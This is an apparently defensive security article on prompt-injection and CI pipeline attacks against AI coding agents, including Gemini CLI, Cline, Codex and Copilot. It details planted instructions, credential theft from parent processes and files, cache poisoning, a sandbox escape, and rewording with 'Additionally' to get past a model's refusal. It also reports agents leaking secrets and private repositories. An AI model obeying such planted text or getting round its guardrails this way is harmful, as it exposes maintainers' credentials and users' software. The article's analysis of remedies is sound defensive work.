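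Adversa AI also tested whole attacks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. The researchers planted instructions in documentation, build files and the output of MCP servers, then checked whether a marker file had changed. The model refused a plain request to run a destructive command but often ran the same command when the request looked like a routine part of building the project.

Besides a weak filter, these attacks needed automatic approval to be on or the container to be off. The attack on Cline's optional checker also required the user to have allowed the file-search program `find`. But the user didn't always have to turn on automatic approval. A malicious repository can include a settings file that makes Aider run the attacker's command as a test after the first edit the user accepts. SecurityWeek quotes the researcher Omer Ben Simon as saying that automatic approval is the default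 in CI jobs.

The test used one model on Macs and didn't cover PowerShell or closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it gives no failure rate for agents in general. The filter results are stronger evidence than the complete attacks because they don't depend on how a model happens to respond, and other researchers can repeat them with the published test cases. Adversa AI reports no replies from the agents' developers.

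### What each remedy would have stopped

Vendors can block more patterns, interpret each command as the shell would, replace free-form commands with fixed ones, or assume a check will fail and isolate the agent. Some of these remedies would have worked much better than others against Meged's attacks.

| Remedy | The quoted Git option | Reading files outside the project | The download counter |
|---|---|---|---|
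| More patterns to block | Stopped only if someone had thought of that option | Stopped only for the commands on the list | Stopped only if someone had thought to block the site |
| A full shell parser | Visible to the checker, but stopped only with a rule about what the option does | The disguised location would be visible, but the list would still be incomplete | Not stopped, because WebFetch doesn't use the shell |
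| Fixed commands with separate arguments | Stopped, if the model can't supply options | Stopped, if a single tool reads files and checks every location | Not stopped, unless WebFetch is just as restricted |
| Isolation, with credentials outside the job | The code would run but find no credentials | Claude could read the file, but the secrets wouldn't be in it | Claude would have no credential to send |

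Adding patterns does little against new attacks, though it is a quick and sensible response to one that has been reported. Adversa AI found that a filter with thirty patterns failed against the five groups of commands as often as one with three.

A parser is a program that breaks a line into its parts according to the rules of the language. Continue uses one to split the command into words, then examines nested commands and checks whether any output goes to another shell. If it finds a variable, it asks the user, because it can't determine what value the variable will have. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could build a similar checker in two days.

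Continue is cautious enough to interrupt the developer for many harmless commands, such as one that creates a folder named after the current month. It also needs someone to answer its prompts. In the command-line version with automatic approval, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and only the six on a list of absolute prohibitions stayed blocked. A CI job is much more like this automatic setup than like a developer working at a desk.

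Even a real parser can miss code. The Black Hat slides describe Gemini CLI's trouble with PowerShell, which can call functions from .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. PowerShell's own parser doesn't classify those calls as commands. In the example, a search for commands found a harmless folder listing but missed the call that opened the calculator.

Fixed commands avoid most of this guesswork. For example, a harness could offer the model a tool that pushes the current branch, and build the argument list itself. The model could not add options, and no shell would interpret the command. Anthropic moved in this direction when it removed `git push` from Claude's shell commands.

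But a coding agent can't work with only a few fixed commands, because it has to build and test whatever the project contains. In one of Adversa AI's tests, Plandex ran `make test`, an ordinary command that follows instructions in the project's Makefile. The attacker had changed the Makefile so that it deleted the user's cloud credentials. A checker that read only the command would have missed this, even if it parsed the shell perfectly.

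The SWE-agent result is the best argument for isolation. A command to delete everything destroyed a disposable container but left the marker file on the computer untouched. A container is less useful against theft if it holds the secrets, as it often does in a CI job. Anthropic's GitHub Action supports a sandbox for shell commands and removes secrets from the environment they receive. But WebFetch runs in the harness, so a sandbox around the shell wouldn't have blocked the requests to Hugging Face.

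Anthropic uses the more complete approach in its own cloud, where a proxy outside the container adds the GitHub token to approved requests. If the action had handled both the GitHub token and the Anthropic key this way, none of Meged's three attacks would have exposed either one, though an attacker could still have misused the proxy.

Adversa AI is more sceptical of containers, arguing that they only move the damage elsewhere and that a sound check on every command is the better defence. This is fair for a developer's laptop, where the agent edits the real project and users often turn the container off. As a stopgap there, the company suggests giving the agent a different home folder, so that programs don't find the developer's SSH keys in the usual place. This is worth doing, but it only changes where programs look by default, and a command that uses the real folder's full path can still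 read the keys unless a sandbox blocks it.

In a CI job, isolation is a safer main defense than command checking, because nobody is there to approve a command the checker can't classify. Some credentials may still have to be inside the job. Novee recommends limiting the permissions of the job's tokens to reduce what a thief could do with them.

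## Gemini CLI: credentials readable from inside the agent's job

Google's open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI, was another target in Meged's Black Hat talk. Google's GitHub Action, `run-gemini-cli`, runs the agent in CI jobs, for example to review pull requests or label new issues. In April 2026, Google fixed two flaws that let outsiders run commands in those jobs. Meged had reported one, and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security the other. In June, Lisichkin found that Google's own workflow lacked part of the fix, which left a way into a Google Cloud project.

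### Automatic trust in unattended jobs

Gemini CLI normally asks developers whether they trust a folder before it loads the project's settings. In headless mode, nobody is at the keyboard to answer. Older versions therefore trusted the folder automatically and loaded settings and environment variables from its `.gemini` subfolder, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory.

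When a CI job reviews an outsider's pull request, the working folder often contains their files, so they could supply those settings. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-12537, locates the flaw in the container launcher, which starts Gemini CLI's sandbox. A malicious `.gemini/.env` file could make the launcher run a command. The record classes this as command injection, so the launcher presumably inserted a value from the file into a command line.

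The command ran directly on the host before the sandbox started, according to a report by Meged's company, Novee, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), so a stricter sandbox would not have helped. A model that resisted every planted instruction would not have helped either, because the model was not involved. OpenAI's cloud had the same weakness when a branch name ran as a command during setup.

Google's advisory scores the two April flaws together at 10.0 out of 10, and the CVE record gives the same score to the launcher flaw alone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists a score of 7.8 under an older version of the scale, the same version Google's advisory used to reach 10.0. A 10.0 is reasonable for a public repository that runs the agent on strangers' pull requests, but too high for a private one where only colleagues can open them.

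### An allowlist that Gemini CLI ignored

Lisichkin's flaw involved the `--yolo` mode, in which Gemini CLI approves every tool call automatically. Google recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that process strangers' issues, so a maintainer might permit only `echo`, which prints text. But older versions ignored such limits in this mode, so any shell command could run.

Pillar's scanner found an exposed workflow in `google/draco`, the repository of a Google library for compressing 3D graphics. The workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue, and it put the issue's text into Gemini's prompt. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, describes planting instructions in an issue there. Gemini followed them and copied the job's environment variables, including a Gemini API key and cloud credentials, into the public issue. Pillar immediately blanked the issue and told Google.

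This test used a live Google repository, so it is good evidence that the prompt injection worked in practice. Lisichkin says the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, whereas Pillar's text never mentioned secrets.

Enforcing the allowlist might not have stopped this attack. The command began with a permitted program for editing GitHub issues and had another command nested inside it, so a filter that checks only the first word would have approved the whole line. Google's April update therefore also blocked nested commands and redirected output. Lisichkin considers those techniques obsolete in Gemini CLI, although Adversa AI's tests of other agents are a reason to be cautious about any such filter. If an allowlist permits `cat`, which displays files, an outsider can also read secrets without disguising the command.

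### How a command reads its parent's secrets

The command in the draco test read the environment variables of its parent process. A process is a running program. When one process starts another, the new one is its child and normally receives a copy of the parent's environment variables. The parent can leave a secret out of that copy, but the secret stays in its own environment:

```
CI job
  |
  +-- Gemini CLI (parent)
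        has the API key, which it needs to call the model
        |
        +-- shell (child)
              starts without the API key
              can read Gemini CLI's environment, which has it
```

The child can do this through the same kind of Linux file that Meged used against Claude Code. Other processes under the same user account can usually read such files. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee's researchers also got around Gemini CLI's environment isolation. A harness can block access to the file by running the shell under a different account or in a sandbox that hides the parent process.

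Secrets can also remain on disk. In Gemini CLI's repository, the maintainers had blanked `GITHUB_TOKEN` for the step that ran the agent and noted in a comment that the step handled untrusted input. But an earlier step had used the token to fetch the code and, by default, saved the token in `.git/config`. The agent could read that file like any other in the project.

The saved token couldn't change code, but it could start other workflows. GitHub stops pushes made with such a token from starting further runs, but it allows direct requests to start a workflow. One workflow in the repository had permission to write code and let whoever started it choose which version of the project to test. An attacker could point it to a branch in their own fork, where the code would steal that workflow's token. The attacker could then use the stolen token to push changes to the main branch of a program that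 many developers install.

Pillar demonstrated this escalation in its own organisation, on copies of the two workflows. It loosened the agent's standing instructions so that Gemini would reliably follow the planted text, so the demonstration shows what a successful injection could have led to, but not how often one would have succeeded against Google's original instructions.

### The April fix and what it broke

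Pillar reported the draco leak on 16 April 2026. The next day, Pillar traced the vulnerable pattern to Google's example workflows and best-practices page, and Google disabled the workflow in several repositories. Pillar submitted the full attack against Gemini CLI's repository on 20 April, and Google published its advisory and fixes on 24 April. The CVE number followed on 24 June.

| Software | Affected versions | Fixed version |
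|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | All before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 |
| Gemini CLI, preview release | 0.40.0-preview.2 | 0.40.0-preview.3 |
| `run-gemini-cli` GitHub Action | All before 0.1.22 | 0.1.22 |

The action installs the latest Gemini CLI unless a workflow specifies a version. Maintainers often pin a version to avoid unexpected changes, but workflows pinned to a flawed version kept using it until maintainers changed the pin.

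Since the update, Gemini CLI in headless mode ignores a folder's settings until the workflow explicitly marks the folder as trusted. This broke workflows that had relied on automatic trust. According to the security vendor Penligent, MCP servers don't connect and custom commands don't load in an untrusted folder. The update also enforced allowlists in `--yolo` mode, so jobs could no longer run commands missing from their lists. Google warned that some of these workflows might "fail silently", so a maintainer may not notice that the agent has stopped doing part of its work.

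Maintainers can restore the settings by setting the variable `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to `true`. Google tells those who handle only trusted input to do this immediately, and those who handle untrusted input to follow its guidance on protecting the workflow first. The variable adds no protection, and a maintainer who sets it only to fix a broken job restores the automatic trust that Google removed.

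OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) includes an AI-generated recommendation that wrongly says to set the variable to `true` when a workflow processes data that isn't fully trusted, as though this would block malicious settings. Google's instructions on the same page say to set it if the data is fully trusted.

Google disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-13745, on 10 September, although version 0.39.1 had already fixed it. A project's `.env` file could direct Gemini CLI to attacker-chosen settings and bypass the trust prompt, much as in the Codex CLI flaw that Check Point found in 2025. Google first scored it 9.2 and later lowered that to 7.7. The flaw affected developers who started the program themselves in a malicious folder, but they had little reason to update quickly because the April advisory had said that the impact was limited to headless mode.

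Nobody seems to have recorded an attack that used CVE-2026-12537. As of 15 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) listed no known exploitation and no exploit code in the main public collections. OffSeq cautions that this lack of evidence doesn't prove safety.

### Cloud access without a stored key

The April changes also stopped Gemini CLI's triage workflow, which sorts new issues, from saving its GitHub token on disk. When Lisichkin returned to the workflow, he looked for another credential and found one for Google Cloud. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) traces how an outsider, starting from a public issue, could have used it to take control of a cloud project.

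A CI job that uses Google Cloud has to prove its identity. One way is to store a long-lived key among the repository's secrets, but a thief can use a stolen key until someone cancels it. Google instead recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which Google accepts GitHub's word about which job is asking:

1. GitHub signs a token for the job that identifies its repository and workflow.
2. The job sends the token to Google, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with rules set by the customer.
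3. Google returns a short-lived access token, with which the job can act as a service account, an account for software instead of a person.

Google's tutorial *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* says this spares customers from rotating keys and from checking that none has leaked into a log. But the job still has to request the signed token from GitHub, so Google's sign-in action wrote a temporary credential for GitHub and the addresses for the exchange with Google to a plaintext file in the working folder. Anyone who obtained this file while the job was running could use it to get new access tokens.

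### From a public issue to the cloud project

In a lab copy of the workflow, Lisichkin first tried to extract the file using only the tools on the allowlist, file reading and `echo`. He asked Gemini to read the file and print its contents to the job's log. The credential was more than 3,000 characters long, and Gemini printed about 900 of them before failing.

During these tests, Pillar's AI testing tool got Gemini to run Python, which the allowlist should have blocked. The workflow stored its allowlist under an old setting name, `coreTools`, while the current Gemini CLI read only a newer one, `tools.core`. The CLI ignored the old setting and, with no allowlist in effect in `--yolo` mode, permitted every tool.

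The April fix enforced only allowlists stored under the new name, so upgrading alone did not protect workflows that still used the old one. A safer program would have stopped with an error on any security setting it didn't recognise. It could also have required an allowlist to run in `--yolo` mode.

When Gemini could run any command, an outside attacker could write an issue that made it send the whole credentials file to their server, then sign in to Google Cloud as the workflow's service account. This account should have had few rights, but Google's setup script had let it impersonate every other service account in the project, including one with the Editor role, which can change most of a project's resources.

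GitHub stopped accepting the credential in the file when the job ended, but an injected command could keep the job running. In Pillar's demonstration, the command sent the file and then waited five minutes, which gave the attacker time to get an access token and move to the more powerful account. Changes made with that account would remain after its token expired.

Pillar ran the whole attack in its lab, again with looser standing instructions for Gemini. A member of Google's reward programme confirmed that the service account in Google's project had the same excessive permission. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage automation, so an attacker would probably have found little else there.

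The potential damage may have been greater for customers, because Google told them in its tutorial to copy and run the same setup script in their own projects, where the Editor role could give access to production systems. A customer was exposed if it had run the script and let an agent with an ineffective allowlist read strangers' text.

Pillar reported the problem on 11 June 2026, and Google made its main fixes by 17 June. Google confirmed the repair on 14 August, and Pillar published three days later. The new script lets the service account create tokens only for itself. But the fix doesn't remove permissions the old script already granted, so companies that ran it should check their projects for the project-wide role `iam.serviceAccountTokenCreator`.

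Google also tightened the limits on Gemini's tools and added the credentials file to `.geminiignore`, a list of files for the agent to skip. That list probably wouldn't stop an unrestricted shell command from opening the file, so the tool limits matter more.

### Removing every readable copy

Hiding a secret from one process protects it only if the agent can't read it from another process or a file. In these workflows, the remaining copies were in different places and need different fixes.

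| Secret | Where the agent's commands could find it | How to remove it from their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API key | The environment of the parent process | Run commands where they can't read the parent, or have a proxy outside the job add the key to requests |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | `.git/config`, after the step that fetched the code | Set `persist-credentials: false` in that step |
| Google Cloud sign-in | A plaintext file in the working folder | Do the cloud work in a separate job that never runs the agent |

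A maintainer can test a workflow by replacing its real secrets with dummy ones and searching for them from the agent's own shell. The search should cover the files and processes that the agent's account can read as well as the shell's environment variables, because checking only the variables would have missed all three copies in the table.

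## Cline and OpenAI's own repository: from an issue to a software release

Removing secrets from an agent's job doesn't protect a project if the job can still change files that a more powerful job uses later. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The most likely way in was an agent that only sorted issues. In November, researchers described a similar route into the releases of OpenAI's Codex.

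### How files pass from one job to another

Each job on GitHub's hosted runners gets a fresh virtual machine, so files normally don't pass from one job to the next. The build cache is a deliberate exception that saves jobs from repeatedly downloading the same packages. A job can save a folder to the cache under a label called a key, and a later job can restore the folder using the same key. The key usually includes a hash of the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, so changing the list triggers a new download.

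The key identifies the list but not the contents of the saved folder. This allows cache poisoning, in which an attacker saves altered files under the key that a release job uses, and the job restores them as it would unaltered files. The altered files can then run with the release job's credentials, which the attacker's first job did not have.

According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), until June 2026 GitHub gave every job a token that could read and write the cache, including jobs that strangers could start, for instance by commenting on an issue. Jobs that run from a repository's default branch share one cache, so files saved by a stranger's job could end up in a scheduled release.

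A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one takes a permission that an issue-sorting job normally lacks. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. It used to do this every 24 hours, but since 20 November 2025 it has done so immediately. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains that an attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the real entries and save new ones under the same keys, within a single job. Khan, who had earlier found the branch-name flaw in a GitHub workflow component, publishes an open-source tool, Cacheract, that automates the technique.

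### Cline's issue-sorting agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude Code on each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. It put the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude use the shell, edit files and fetch web pages.

The job looked fairly safe judging by its credentials alone. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push changes, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*. The only other secret was an Anthropic API key.

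Khan tested the workflow in a copy of the repository, with his own API key. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed the package in every attempt. npm packages can include a script that runs during installation, so Claude started Khan's code without having seen it.

The valuable credentials were in another workflow, which published a test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC each night. It restored packages from the shared cache and held publishing tokens for npm, Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions, and Open VSX, a registry for similar editors. Willison (2026) points out that the issue-sorting and nightly workflows used the same cache key. But Khan says that any job could write to the cache under any key, even if its workflow didn't use caching, so giving them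 different keys would have made little difference.

Anyone with the tokens for Cline's nightly releases could publish to all of Cline's users, even though the workflow for production releases didn't restore anything from the cache. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher instead of a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. npm can tie a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

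Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. But the approval was a step in Cline's own workflow, so a thief with a token could bypass it by uploading a release directly to the registry.

### From the report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He tried again on 8 January, on 18 January (in a message to Cline's chief executive) and on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

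By then, someone had probably already broken in. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs had failed when the clean-up step of the component that fetches the code stopped without any output, which is typical of Cacheract. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

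The audit was right about the releases, but one of the stolen credentials, an npm token, still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong token. Its staff had then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens and found none, but that page didn't list the stolen one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, also attributes the release to a compromised npm token. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and an installation script that added OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to the user's computer.

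StepSecurity's monitoring detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. Anyone who installed the latest version in the eight hours between the release and the clean version also got OpenClaw. StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, which probably overstates the number of affected developers. The release did not affect Cline's extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains editors.

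Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and says that no malicious code reached anyone. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the overall impact as low. That describes the damage fairly, but the damage was limited by the attacker's choice of payload. The installation script could just as easily have copied SSH keys and GitHub tokens. Most people would also object to having an AI agent installed on their computer without their permission.

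### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Working only in his own copy of Cline's repository, Khan demonstrated that an issue title could make Claude run an outsider's code. He described the rest of the attack based on Cline's workflow files and his experience with cache poisoning elsewhere. He didn't poison Cline's real cache or take its tokens.

The attacker used a real token to publish a real release, but how they got the token is less certain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The failed nightly jobs are good evidence of cache poisoning, because they showed a telltale sign of Cacheract and ran in the workflow that held the tokens. They are weaker evidence that the intruder got in through the issue-sorting agent, which Khan calls "the most obvious path". One person may have stolen the token and another used it.

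Khan published before Cline had fixed the flaw, but this doesn't seem to have caused the break-in, because the suspicious failures began nine days before he published. He acknowledges that his public tool may have helped the intruder. Cline admitted that its response had been unacceptably slow. Acting on the 1 January report would have closed the route about a month before the first sign of an intruder.

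The failed revocation mattered as much as the agent did. By 17 February, the vulnerable workflow had been gone for eight days, but the attacker no longer needed it because the credential still worked. Cline now confirms a revocation by testing whether the old credential has stopped working, instead of relying on a management page.

Cline has also replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a specified workflow. The workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token signed by GitHub, much as Gemini CLI's workflow did with Google Cloud. Endor Labs says Cline's maintainers had set up trusted publishing before the attack, but the stolen token bypassed it. A project that adopts trusted publishing therefore still has to find and revoke its old tokens.

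### Limits on the shared cache

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has by default given a job read-only access to the cache if the job runs from the default branch and someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that starts it. Cline's issue-sorting workflow met both conditions, so the same attack would now fail when the job tried to save its poisoned files.

The rule depends on what started the job, not on whose text the job reads, and scheduled jobs can still write to the cache. If a project runs its agent every night on that day's issues, instead of on each one as it arrives, strangers' text again reaches a job that can write to the cache. Maintainers can close this gap with `cache-mode`, a newer GitHub setting that restricts cache access for a single workflow or job.

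Khan recommends that jobs with publishing credentials not use a cache at all, which adds a few minutes to each release. Cline has made this change. It is the more dependable of the two measures because it protects the release even if another job can still write to the cache.

### Depi's route to the Codex package

OpenAI's public repository for Codex also had an agent that read new issues, but only to suggest labels for them. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, published on 11 November 2026, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how an outsider might have used the agent to publish a malicious version of Codex. Both are researchers at Depi, which sells software for finding attacks of this kind. They write that Depi's own scanner had flagged the workflow and that customers had taken the warning for a false alarm.

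Any GitHub user could start the workflow, which put the text of each issue into Codex's prompt. In Depi's tests, planted instructions led Codex to run shell commands, as in the Cline case, but here the commands ran in a Linux sandbox that restricted access to files, processes and network connections.

Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, attributes the escape to a debugging channel that the runner, the GitHub program that runs each job, had left in the machine's folder for temporary files. The sandbox blocked ordinary network connections but not this channel, through which the researchers could read the runner's memory. The memory contained two tokens that the workflow had kept out of the agent's environment: `GITHUB_TOKEN` and a token for the runner's own services. These tokens belonged to the runner, whereas those in the Gemini CLI case belonged to the agent's parent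 process.

With the tokens, Depi could prepare a poisoned cache entry for a workflow that built and tested Codex and had more permissions. When that workflow restored the entry, a malicious file could land in its working folder and run during the tests. The attacker would then create a fake Codex release. When a maintainer deleted it, a workflow that the attacker had prepared would start and could obtain the signed token that npm accepts for trusted publishing.

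Worty and Madder write that the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" of OpenAI's npm package, but the evidence Antipov describes supports a narrower claim. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment and didn't publish a malicious version of Codex. It tested the escape with a sandbox setting that let the agent write files, while OpenAI's workflow used a read-only setting, and nobody has shown that the escape worked under that setting. The cache step also depends on permissions that GitHub began to restrict in June, and the last step needed a maintainer to delete the fake release.

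Depi reported the problem through Bugcrowd, and OpenAI has repaired the workflow. Antipov wrote on 15 November that the repair was complete but did not say when it was made. By then OpenAI had paid an initial reward of $1,000, and the final assessment was still pending. The route has no CVE number, there is no sign that anyone tampered with the released package, and Codex users don't need to update anything.

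The workflow now sends the issue to a model that has no tools for running commands, instead of to the agent. This is a better fix than a stronger sandbox because choosing a label never required a shell, only the text of the issue and a list of labels. A stranger can still trick the model, but if the workflow accepts only labels from its list, the worst result is a wrong label.

### An instruction file that a later run trusted

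In research for Novee, Meged also found a way to get from one Codex run to another without using the cache. An OpenAI workflow ran Codex twice in the same working folder, and the second run had more privileges. According to Witts, an attacker could use the first run to write malicious instructions to `AGENTS.md`, which the second run would then load as trusted.

Project maintainers use the `AGENTS.md` file to tell agents how to work on the code, for example which tests to run. Codex reads the file before starting any task. The security company Backslash found that, in unattended mode, Codex follows the file without asking anyone to approve the resulting commands.

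This makes `AGENTS.md` a good place to hide a prompt injection. The model may have been trained to distrust a stranger's text in an issue, but instructions in `AGENTS.md` appear to come from the maintainers. They also stay there for every later run in that folder. A malicious-code scanner may miss them because they are ordinary prose.

An attacker could also change `AGENTS.md` through a malicious package that the project depends on, without an earlier agent run. NVIDIA has studied this attack, and its recommendations include pinning exact package versions and monitoring the file for unexpected changes.

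OpenAI responded to Novee's report by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs, so a file written in one job no longer reaches the next unless the workflow copies it across. A project that needs to pass one agent's changes to a second agent could take `AGENTS.md` from the last reviewed version of the code instead of from the changed folder.

### Whether the sandbox worked as designed

Both of OpenAI's reported fixes changed workflows, which fits the view that the Codex sandbox had worked as designed. That view is largely right for `AGENTS.md`. A coding agent needs to write files in its working folder, and a sandbox can't determine which of those files a later run will treat as instructions. The mistake was giving the folder to a second run with more privileges.

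It is harder to accept for Depi's escape. In its favour, the debugging channel belonged to GitHub's runner and not to Codex, and the sandbox blocked the ordinary network connections it was meant to block. But people use a sandbox so that a misled agent can't reach other programs on the machine, and in Depi's test the agent read another program's memory. If the design allows that, it doesn't suit CI jobs. OpenAI's strongest point is that its own workflow used the stricter, read-only setting, under which Depi hasn't shown an escape.

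### Which separation would have broken each chain

The four cases differ in how far they went, but in each one a job with few privileges would have supplied something that a more privileged job used without checking it.

| Case | How far it went | What would have passed between the jobs | Separation that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's research on Cline | Commands run in a copy of the repository | Packages in the shared cache | No cache in jobs with publishing tokens |
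| The attack on Cline | A real release, downloaded about 4,000 times | Probably packages in the shared cache | The same, and after the theft, revoking the right token |
| Depi's research on Codex | Commands run and tokens read in a test environment | A file in the shared cache | No cache writes from jobs that strangers can start |
| Novee's research on Codex | A second, more privileged run loaded planted instructions | `AGENTS.md` in a shared folder | Separate jobs with separate folders |

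Removing shell access from the agents that sorted and labelled issues would have stopped both the Cline and the Depi routes at the start. If the workflow in Novee's case needed Codex to edit code, that wouldn't have been an option, and the only choice would have been to control what the second run accepted from the first.

The real attack was the simplest of the four. If the attacker got in through Cline's agent, they had no sandbox to escape, because the agent's shell ran without one. The stolen token worked from anywhere and stayed valid long enough for the attacker to wait until after Cline had announced that the problem was solved. Depi's route required a sandbox escape, a poisoned cache, a fake release and a maintainer who deleted it, and an attacker would have had to use the final token during the short time it was valid.

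Depi's plan shows a limit of Cline's remedy, trusted publishing. It removes the stored token, but npm then accepts releases from any code that runs in the approved workflow. Since the attack, each Cline release on npm has included a signed record of the workflow run and source code it came from. This record would expose a release like 2.3.0, which someone uploaded with a stolen token. But a release built from a poisoned cache could still have a valid record, because it would come from the right workflow and source code, with the attacker's files added during the build.

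## GitHub's agent workflows: leaks that need no injected command

Command checks and sandboxes restrict what an agent can run, but they do much less to stop it from leaking private information through the tools it is supposed to use, such as those for reading files and posting comments. In July 2026, Noma Security demonstrated such a leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows and named it GitLost.

GitHub released Agentic Workflows in February 2026. A maintainer describes a task, such as answering new issues, in plain language in a text file, and GitHub's compiler turns the file into a CI job. An agent such as Claude or GitHub's Copilot then carries out the task.

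### A public issue that asked for a private file

In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written to look like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. It included a question about the contents of other repositories' READMEs, the files that introduce each project. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the files and posted their contents in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the comment contained the READMEs of one private and one public repository. A third repository named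 in the issue had no README.

The organisation had permitted every step: reading the issue, reading the repositories and posting a comment. Together, those permissions let an outsider read a file they couldn't open directly.

GitHub had guardrails against this, and the model at first refused. The researchers kept rewording the request and found that putting "Additionally" in front got it past the guardrails. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports Noma's explanation that the model then treated the request as part of a task it had already begun. Blocking that word would achieve little, because an attacker can open more issues and try other phrases.

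### How much of this was GitHub's fault

Noma used its own repositories, so no company lost data. The agent also had private access that GitHub doesn't grant by default. It can normally read only the current repository and public ones. To read any others, it needs a personal access token, which someone has to create and add to the workflow. If that token is a classic one, the agent may be able to read every repository its creator can.

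Expert Insights therefore calls the workflow misconfigured, while Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. The person who added the token made the leak possible, but GitHub's software could have blocked it. GitHub's records show which repositories are private and which comments are public, yet the software had no rule against copying from one to the other.

Noma slightly overstates the attack by calling it silent and unauthenticated. Opening an issue requires a GitHub account, and the agent posts its reply on a public page where maintainers can see it. Still, the attacker only has to copy the reply before someone deletes it.

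GitHub knew that Noma was going to publish. Noma had proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't added one or responded to questions from The Register.

### Credentials posted on GitHub

Three months earlier, the security researcher Aonan Guan had shown that agents could publish credentials in much the same way. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents, two of which Guan tested with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the servers through which attackers direct hacked machines. In these attacks, the attacker used GitHub instead of such a server.

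| Agent | Entry point | Credentials | Way out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The Anthropic API key and `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A comment on the pull request, or the job's log | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one program, added security advice to its documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI's GitHub Action | An issue's title and comments | The Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | Google accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
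| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Instructions hidden in an issue | Four credentials, including `GITHUB_TOKEN` and a personal access token | A file in a pull request | GitHub closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |

In the agents for Claude and Copilot, the planted text led the model to run an ordinary program that lists running programs and their environment variables. The harness allowed this command, so the attack did not have to bypass it.

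In the Claude case, the harness put the pull request's title directly into the prompt and set no limits on the agent's tools. Claude presented the stolen credentials as a security finding, which the job then posted. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, so a stranger could attack only projects that had overridden this default, and Guan notes that such projects exist.

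Copilot was the hardest target because GitHub had added three defences around the model. The first removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment but, as with Gemini CLI, the shell could still read them from its parent process. It could also read them from the process that ran an MCP server. The second scanned each change for text that looked like a token. Guan had the agent encode its output, so the scanner found no token prefixes. The third was a network filter, but it allowed connections to GitHub, and the agent sent the file there.

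A person had to assign the issue to Copilot, but this gave little protection. The attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which the model received but GitHub did not display on the page, so the person saw only a harmless request.

The vendors' responses left the basic arrangement in place. Anthropic stated that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limitation is reasonable for a team that reviews only its colleagues' work, but a public project can't know in advance who will write its next pull request. Guan points out that the program Anthropic blocked was only one way to get at the variables, and he recommends an allowlist of tools instead. GitHub first called the Copilot problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent evidence from Copilot's own code, GitHub called it an architectural limitation and said it was looking for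 ways to restrict access further.

### Willison's three conditions

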